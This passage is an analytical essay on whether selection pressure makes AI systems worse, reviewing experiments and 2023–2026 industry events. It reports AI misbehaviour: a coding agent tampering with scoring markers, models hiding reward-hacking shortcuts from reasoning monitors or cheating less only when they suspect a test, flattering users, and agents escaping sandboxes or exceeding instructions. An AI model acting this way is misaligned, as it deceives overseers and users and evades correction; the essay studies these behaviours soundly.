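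The effect depends a good deal on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections rose again, by an average of 18 and 19 percent respectively. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

The falsehoods were mostly small. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, and no one rewarded lying itself. This resembles Hendrycks's case of a company that copies a profitable sales agent without knowing why it sells. But an economist would also expect a seller to exaggerate more if paid to persuade and never penalized for lying.

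Real customers may be less forgiving than simulated ones, because they can look things up, return the product or complain to a regulator. El and Zou did ask people to compare Llama's sales pitches, and people preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 percent). This confirms that the pitches had become more persuasive, but these people hadn't bought the product and then discovered that the case wasn't silicone.

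The design also leaves out most features of an evolving market. The competing drafts came from the same model, each model was trained on the examples only once, and no company copied another. El and Zou compared each trained model with its original, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from the audience's choices and how much from further training of any kind. Training a third model on randomly chosen drafts would help separate the two effects.

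Competition can also benefit customers. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2024), AI agents ran restaurants in a virtual town and competed for diners, and the restaurants improved.

### Cooperation over generations

El and Zou's models competed only for an audience's approval. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language model agents interact with each other and passed the winners' strategies to the next generation.

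Twelve agents began with 10 units each and met in pairs. In each meeting, one agent could give away some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its units. No two agents met twice, so an agent could not repay a donor. But a donor could see how much the recipient had given in the previous round, and a little about how earlier partners had behaved. This made indirect reciprocity possible, because a generous agent might receive gifts from strangers.

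Vallinder and Hughes ran an experiment with ten generations of agents, five times with each of three models from 2024. After 12 rounds, the richer half of each generation survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies as advice and wrote their own.

- **Claude 3.5 Sonnet:** cooperation grew in three runs out of five. In those runs the first generation gave away 50 to 54 percent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed.
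- **Gemini 1.5 Flash:** several runs became more cooperative and then collapsed.
- **GPT-4o:** agents ended with fewer resources over the generations in all five runs, though the decline was small in absolute terms.

In a second experiment, an agent could spend units to punish another, which lost two units for every unit spent. More of the Claude runs succeeded than in the first experiment, although Claude agents punished in only 0.06 percent of meetings. Gemini agents punished in 14 percent, which made them much poorer.

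Reputation was important. When donors could look back only one step instead of three, cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and Gemini's gains disappeared. This fits Hendrycks's view that AIs could reciprocate with one another. It doesn't challenge his view that they would have no reason to reciprocate with people, because the game included no people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that society would not want some kinds of cooperation, such as AI agents from different companies agreeing to raise prices.

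These results are hard to attribute to selection. Giving can increase because generous agents survive (selection, in the terms of the Price equation) or because new agents write more generous strategies than the ones they read (transmission). Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, but they did not measure the two effects separately. The decline in giving among GPT-4o agents may therefore be due as much to the model's own tendency toward caution as to any advantage of selfishness.

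Five runs per model is also very few, and every agent in a run used the same model. A run cost about ten dollars with Claude and nine cents with Gemini, so it should be easy to repeat the experiment with many more runs and current models.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) mixed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models played against classic strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move, and strategies that scored well made up a larger share of the players in the next phase. Over seven tournaments, the models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave reasons for them.

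The main variable was the chance that a match would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 percent. With the usual payoffs of 5 for betraying a cooperator, 3 each for cooperating and 1 each for mutual betrayal, the threat of lasting retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. Cooperation therefore makes sense in the first two settings but not in the third, where an average match lasts only 1.3 rounds.

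The companies' models differed consistently. Google's exploited partners that were too trusting, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. OpenAI's models were among the most cooperative here, but GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in Vallinder and Hughes's game. Neither game is a sound basis for calling a particular company's AI selfish or kind. The tournaments tested fixed models, so selection changed how common each model was but not how it behaved.

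### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Selection can change the agents themselves, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with one agent and archived each modified version that still worked and could still edit code. Agents that scored better on programming tests were more likely to become parents, but weaker ones stayed available in case their descendants proved useful. Boudry calls this ordinary breeding, while his opponents consider it closer to an ecosystem.

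After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 percent for the first agent. It had gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and it now tried several solutions and compared them. Only the code around the agent's language model evolved, so the experiment can't show whether this kind of selection would alter a model's goals.

Zhang and her colleagues also prevented the agents from changing the archive or how parents were chosen. An agent could rewrite its tools but couldn't choose how many offspring it had, so the experiment is a fairly strict breeder scenario.

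Even so, one agent cheated in a side experiment. The task was to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. The scoring program looked for special markers in the agent's logs. Despite instructions not to tamper with the markers, the agent removed them and got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers caught this because they could read the agent's code and trace its ancestry.

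Later systems have relaxed some of the restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey of such agents, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their whole line of descendants performs. This is closer to biological fitness, because an agent with a mediocre score can still be chosen if its descendants do well. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the more recent Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that modifies them. People still write the tests in these systems. An agent that could change the tests or obtain its own computers would be much closer to controlling its own reproduction.

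### Whether selection removes a trait or hides it

Ofria's programs passed his test without losing the trait he was testing for. Google has since reported something similar in a language model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working out an answer. A shortcut here means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the task, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug.

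Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that the model's use of shortcut-related words fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in its answers rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

The drop in suspicious words was misleading, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 open and 11 silent, and that the total rose by 26 percent, as the signs of shortcuts did. It would then have taken 80 open shortcuts and 46 silent ones. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when open shortcuts had fallen by about a tenth and silent ones had quadrupled.

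In a similar run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. But the run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and one comparison isn't enough to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so they may be able to leave things out more easily than other models.

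A penalty for mentioning a shortcut can remove the shortcut or just hide it, depending on how much hiding it lowers the model's score. Suppose the shortcut adds 10 points, mentioning it subtracts 15, and taking it silently subtracts 4 because the model has to manage without notes. Compared with honest work, the open shortcut then loses 5 points and the silent one gains 6, so training favors the silent one. Raising the penalty from 15 to 1,000 changes nothing, because a silent shortcut never incurs it. Training favors honest work only if hiding the shortcut subtracts more than 10 points, or if the developers fix the task so that the shortcut adds less than 4.

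Ofria's last remedy worked for this reason. He stopped testing for a sign of fast copying and measured the copying itself, where it mattered. Developers can sometimes do the same by repairing a faulty test, as researchers did in several of Lehman's stories. This is harder for a trait like honesty, which nobody can measure directly.

Hiding is not inevitable: in *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that lightly penalizing suspicious reasoning made models more capable and better behaved. Models can also hide shortcuts without any penalty for mentioning them. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting far from its original way of writing led models that cheated to describe an honest attempt to solve the problem in their notes.

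Training also can't reward a shortcut that a model never tries. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of loophole. In *Investigating reward hacking*, they report that Qwen models learned to exploit the loopholes very slowly unless asked to look for them. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models more readily carried cheating over to new problems. This illustrates Lewontin's variation condition, since the same reward had different effects depending on what the model was already inclined to try.

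A lower rate of cheating on a test could mean either that the trait has gone or that it no longer shows. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, and either explanation could apply to them. To help explain such changes, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, much as Soubki and colleagues did with the Price equation. If developers knew that a penalty had made a model less open about cheating, they would at least know not to treat that change as an improvement.

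### Harmful behavior and a drive to spread

Several of these experiments support the claim that rewarding a system for success can make it behave worse, even if nobody intends it. Qwen invented facts that appealed to its audience, an evolved program crashed its opponents, and a coding agent tampered with its own logs. In each case the harm followed from what people had chosen to reward. A company that rewards a system for sales without checking for lies should expect some, whether or not it thinks of the process as evolution.

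These experiments provide much less support for the claim that selection gives AIs a drive to spread themselves. A drive here means an aim that a system pursues in different situations, finding new ways to achieve it when someone blocks the old ones. El and Zou rewarded messages, which had no bearing on whether the model would stay in use. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to gather as many units as possible and that the best half would survive, so an agent that hoarded units was following instructions.

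Ray's and Ofria's programs spread themselves only because copying was built into them from the start. Ofria's case comes closest to a drive, since his programs found a new way around each of his first two obstacles. But no individual program could change its approach. The population adapted as programs died and different ones replaced them. An AI agent that understood the obstacle could adapt within a single task, which would make it much harder to control.

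There is some evidence that rewarding one bad behavior can lead to others. In the experiments that reproduced cheating with open models, models that had learned to exploit faulty tests sometimes behaved very badly in unrelated evaluations. A drive to spread might conceivably begin this way. But the bad behavior appeared in only some evaluations, its rate was not consistently high, and the researchers had rewarded cheating on programming problems rather than anything that helped the model survive.

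A more direct experiment would breed two lines of agents from the same model for many generations. In one line, people would choose the survivors by how well they did their work. In the other, the agents that users kept longest would be copied most. The researchers would then give both lines an unfamiliar job in which an agent could make itself hard to replace only by doing the job worse. If agents from the second line made themselves hard to replace far more often, and found other ways to do it after the researchers blocked the first, selection would have produced something like a drive.

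## What companies, users and governments have done since 2023

Events since 2023 offer a rough check on what Hendrycks and colleagues expected. A case fits an explanation based on ordinary incentives if people acted on a gain or loss they could foresee. It fits one based on selection if a variant became more common because people copied it or kept using it, most clearly when nobody had wanted the trait that spread. Many cases fit both, since a company can deliberately copy a rival's product and get an unwanted trait along with it.

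### Values and money at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to benefit humanity without having to earn a return. By 2019 it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals, so it set up a company whose investors could earn a limited profit. Several employees who cared about safety later left and founded Anthropic, which at first focused on safety research and then decided it had to sell products too. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that employees' safety values, however sincere, "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures".

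Both companies have since moved further in the same direction. OpenAI removed the limit on investors' profits when it restructured in 2025. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion, the largest such offering ever, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Ordinary incentives explain this well. Advanced models are expensive to build, investors want a return, and the managers knew both facts when they decided. Selection among companies would require careful companies to shrink while careless ones grew or were imitated more. Yet both companies survived, and Anthropic, which was founded to be more careful, reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The history fits both the selection explanation, that Anthropic grew because it had become less careful, and the possibility that customers liked its caution.

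In an early exception to the pattern, Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure the model was safe, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations. The company released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had become hugely popular. Anthropic had given up a chance to be first, though ChatGPT's success may then have made further waiting look pointless.

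### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem" in which the least careful developers set the pace if one careful developer stops while others continue. Semafor reported one executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

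This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues predicted, but it supports their economic argument more than their evolutionary one. Selection acts on differences in how widely things have already spread, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Managers guessed what their rivals would do and changed the rule in advance, much as players do in a game-theory model.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. It said that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that a single company might find some of the promised safeguards impossible. On the last point, it cited a RAND report's judgment that no one could currently protect fully against the most capable state hackers, so even a company without rivals would have struggled to keep that part of the promise.

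Under the replacement, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if its precautions fall short of those of its close competitors and all of those competitors can show that their models are safe. Neither condition covers what seems the most likely case in a race, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

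Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. If other companies weakened their promises because Anthropic had, that would be horizontal transmission of a bad trait. But OpenAI had made its precautions depend on rivals earlier, writing in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic may have followed OpenAI's example, or both may have responded to the same pressure.

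### Faster progress and the case against Anthropic

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues imagined AI doing AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its software, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent 11 weeks examining the effect and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

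*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) puts the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the tests. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, perhaps because part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

METR measured how capable Anthropic's models were, not how they behaved toward people, so its results don't show whether the models are becoming more selfish. The results do matter for how fast selection could work, because a favored trait needs half as many months to spread if new models arrive twice as often. AIs are also taking a larger part in making their successors, although people still decide which ones to keep. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds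 it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Because of this ordinary competitive incentive, the public learned less about a question of safety.

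Two weeks later, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized the MisAnthropic Statement. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the movement to build AI as fast as possible. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center also objected to the dropped commitment and accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

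Hendrycks directs the Center, so the statement is not independent support for his theory. It also fits awkwardly with what he wrote in 2023, because if no company's values can survive competition, it is hard to blame any one company for the race. The statement makes more sense as an attempt to change incentives, since a company that loses staff, customers or investors by racing has a reason to slow down. It had little visible effect on investors, who bought the shares anyway.

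AI companies often justify racing by claiming they can do it more safely than their competitors. So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary. This moral argument doesn't depend on either theory.

### Companies that slowed down

In the second half of 2026, the same two companies repeatedly held back work on their most advanced models.

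| When | Company | What it did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some advanced training for about two weeks | An unreleased model had escaped its isolated test environment |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | AI agents had exceeded their instructions |
| Late September | OpenAI | Held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not meet the company's safety standard |
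| November to January | Anthropic | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

These events suggest that values have some chance against competition, but OpenAI had other reasons to stop, and even managers who cared only about profit might have paused. The August pause came after the escape that Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) describes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company had also learned from a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that isolated environments alone could not contain its strongest systems. In September its agents entered government websites without permission. AI companies were also facing lawsuits over loss of control.

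Employees may have mattered too. The 2023 papers say little about them, except as people whose good intentions are overridden by competition. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes resignations and warnings from former researchers before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a pause coordinated with rivals. The article also mentions a possible self-interested motive. OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, and a pause in training could have freed some capacity. Nothing shows that this was the motive, but outsiders can't rule it out.

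GPT-6.1 Astra is especially relevant to the evolutionary argument. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. One would expect persistence to spread, because customers like agents that finish the job. In this case, OpenAI noticed the harmful side of that persistence and withheld the model. This is an example of domestication as Boudry and Friederich describe it, though it helped that the bad behavior was visible.

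Anthropic's delay is harder to explain by immediate self-interest. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was substantial when American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. One reader pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic slowed down alone, nine months after giving up its promise to do so. Its new policy probably didn't require any of these steps, since the company had no clear lead.

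The six-week delay may hardly slow the race, even if it noticeably hurts a company's competitive position. The AI Futures Project modeled its effect, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Other research continues during the six weeks and produces most of the progress in the model.

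Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using a new model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that if the experiment lasted throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. That would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Lifland thinks even this is too short, and that making the risk very small would take years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

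Of these measures, a waiting period comes closest to addressing the concern about natural selection. It limits how quickly one generation of AIs can influence the next, which gives people time to examine a model before its behavior is passed on to its successors. A six-week delay in training shifts the schedule without changing how one generation influences the next.

### Safety practices that spread

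Competition can also spread precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and accepts that the race to the bottom is also real.

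In evolutionary terms, a safety practice gains fitness by attracting staff and spreads when rivals imitate it. Amodei is not a neutral source, but some cases fit this account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups would examine its work from inside the company, a step Anthropic had already committed to.

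Government requests could also explain both cases. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in autumn 2023, and the White House accord of September 2026 recommended outside evaluators across the industry. Companies given the same request will start to look alike even if they ignore each other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that occasional decisions to slow down were no substitute for a pace that outsiders could verify at every company.

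### Users who liked being flattered

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed poor decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

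This is one of the best real examples of a harmful trait that spread without anybody asking for it. People rewarded answers they liked, and the model began to flatter them. An economist would say that OpenAI got the behavior it rewarded, which is also true. Anyone might have predicted the result from the reward, but not from the company's intentions alone. The quick withdrawal shows that selection by approval has limits, because many users disliked open flattery once they noticed it.

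GPT-4o's later history fits the 2023 predictions better. Hendrycks and colleagues expected people to grow attached to charming AIs and to protest when a company proposed to remove them. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users complained that they had lost a friend or a creative partner. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer in response to the complaints. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day.

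All of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection were present, and none required GPT-4o to want to survive. The models differed in manner, GPT-4o's warmth kept it in use about six months longer, and its successor took on some of that warmth.

But the GPT-4o case also resembles New Coke. In 1985 Coca-Cola changed its recipe, customers protested, and the company brought the old drink back within three months. Businesses often keep a product that loyal customers will pay for. On the evolutionary account, this might matter more with AI because a trait that makes people defend a system can spread even if it doesn't improve the system's work. GPT-4o's defenders delayed its retirement but couldn't prevent it, so the effect has been real but weak so far.

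### The military as a customer

In early 2026, the US defense department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department the same day.

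This looks a lot like Hendrycks's side-constraint example. A supplier whose AI came with extra rules lost a powerful customer, and a rival took its place. Ordinary incentives are enough to explain the outcome, because the buyer knew what it wanted and said so. It is also selection in Hendrycks's broad sense, since the department was choosing which systems to keep.

The pressure went in both directions, however, because different customers rewarded opposite traits. OpenAI said that its agreement contained similar limits, so the department did not simply replace a constrained system with an unconstrained one. Meanwhile, so many people downloaded Claude that it became the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

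On February 24 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and two days later it refused the department's terms. A simple theory about values can't easily explain both decisions. The military contract was worth up to $200 million, a small part of the company's revenue, though the label also threatened its business with military contractors. A pause might have made it fall behind the other leading developers. Perhaps Anthropic keeps its promises when the harm to its business is small enough to bear, as an economist would expect of most companies.

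### Learning from a rival's model

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2023 that rivals imitate successful AIs, so traits can pass from one company to another. The most direct form of imitation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to imitate it. Anthropic reported that when it released a new model during one of these campaigns, one of the companies, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, the imitators were following whichever version performed best, which is how selection with horizontal transmission would work.

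They were also saving money, an advantage they could see without a theory of evolution. Anthropic has an interest in emphasizing the copying because it competes with the companies it accused.

Anthropic warned that copied models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A developer that wants Claude's programming skill will ask it programming questions and has no reason to collect its refusals. This matters to the evolutionary argument because copying would then pass on abilities more readily than safeguards, even if nobody preferred unsafe models.

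A model trained on another model's output can also pick up unwanted traits along with the wanted ones. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model then named the owl as its favorite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect appeared when both models came from the same original model and generally did not when they came from different ones. Hidden transfer of this kind is therefore unlikely between American and Chinese models, which usually have different origins. But a model can still learn a habit such as flattery from text that openly displays it. To find out whether this has happened, researchers would need to compare the Chinese models trained on American models' output with similar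 models that were not.

### Safer models or better recognition of tests

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less on complex tasks, according to the report that Cawley covers. This harmful trait may therefore have become rarer from one release to the next, but the drop could also come from newer models being better at recognizing tests.

A newer model can cheat less in tests because it suspects them more often, without being more honest outside them. Suppose an older model suspects a test in 10 of 100 runs and cheats in none of those, but cheats in 40 of the other 90. A newer model suspects a test in 60 of 100 runs, also cheats in none of those, and cheats in 18 of the other 40. The overall cheating rate falls from 40 to 18 percent, but in runs where the models suspect no test, it is about 44 percent for the older model and 45 percent for the newer one.

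If the improvement is real, ordinary incentives can explain it, because customers want the work done properly and developers have good reason to train cheating away. The worry is that this training also favored models that recognize tests, much as Ofria's programs came to behave well only when tested. Comparing cheating rates only in runs where the model showed no sign of suspecting a test would be a useful check, though it would miss a model that suspected one without showing it.

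### What governments have agreed

Governments have mostly treated the race as a collective action problem. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. So far the compact is a proposal, and it includes no penalty for countries that ignore it.

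The United States and China have taken a smaller but more definite step. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his essay. A hotline addresses the danger of a "flash war" by giving each side a way to check whether an apparent attack was an accident. Neither side has to give up its place in the race, which probably made the hotline easier to accept. Amodei wants more cooperation with China on safety but also wants to keep the export controls that limit its access to advanced chips.

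Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, while US federal policy has turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed that all developers show adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability, and it described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage.

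The economic account would predict all of this. Companies and countries that fear falling behind ask for rules that also bind their rivals, and they agree most readily when restraint requires them to give up little. The evolutionary account makes no different prediction here, but it does draw attention to a gap in the international measures, none of which limits what systems people may copy or how much AIs may contribute to building other AIs.

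### What a comparison would need

Every leading developer has faced strong competition since 2023, so there is no similar company without rivals for comparison. We can't tell whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause without competition, or dropped it anyway because the tests were ambiguous and the safeguards too difficult. The 2023 prediction also included no dates or amounts. A supporter can therefore count the broken promise as a success and call the pauses too short to matter, while a critic can cite the pauses as evidence against the prediction and discount the broken promise.

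The companies' own explanations are weak evidence. A company that says its competitors left it no choice, or that it stopped for safety, may be telling the truth, but it would have reason to say so either way, since the first claim is a convenient excuse and the second is good publicity. Newspapers also tend to report the dramatic cases. The evolutionary account is mostly about smaller changes, such as a change in an AI's manner that makes it slightly harder to give up, which could spread for years without being reported.

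Even a sudden change can be hard to interpret. OpenAI altered several things in the April 2025 update, including how the model used memory and recent data. The company suspected that changes which had each looked helpful had together made the model flatter people.

Companies may already have better evidence than the anecdotes available to outsiders. Developers routinely give different versions of a model to randomly chosen, and therefore comparable, groups of users and watch which version people prefer, as OpenAI did before that update. If companies also measured how much each version flattered or deceived people, and published the results with the number of users who stayed, outsiders could calculate the covariance in the Price equation and estimate whether those traits help a real product spread.
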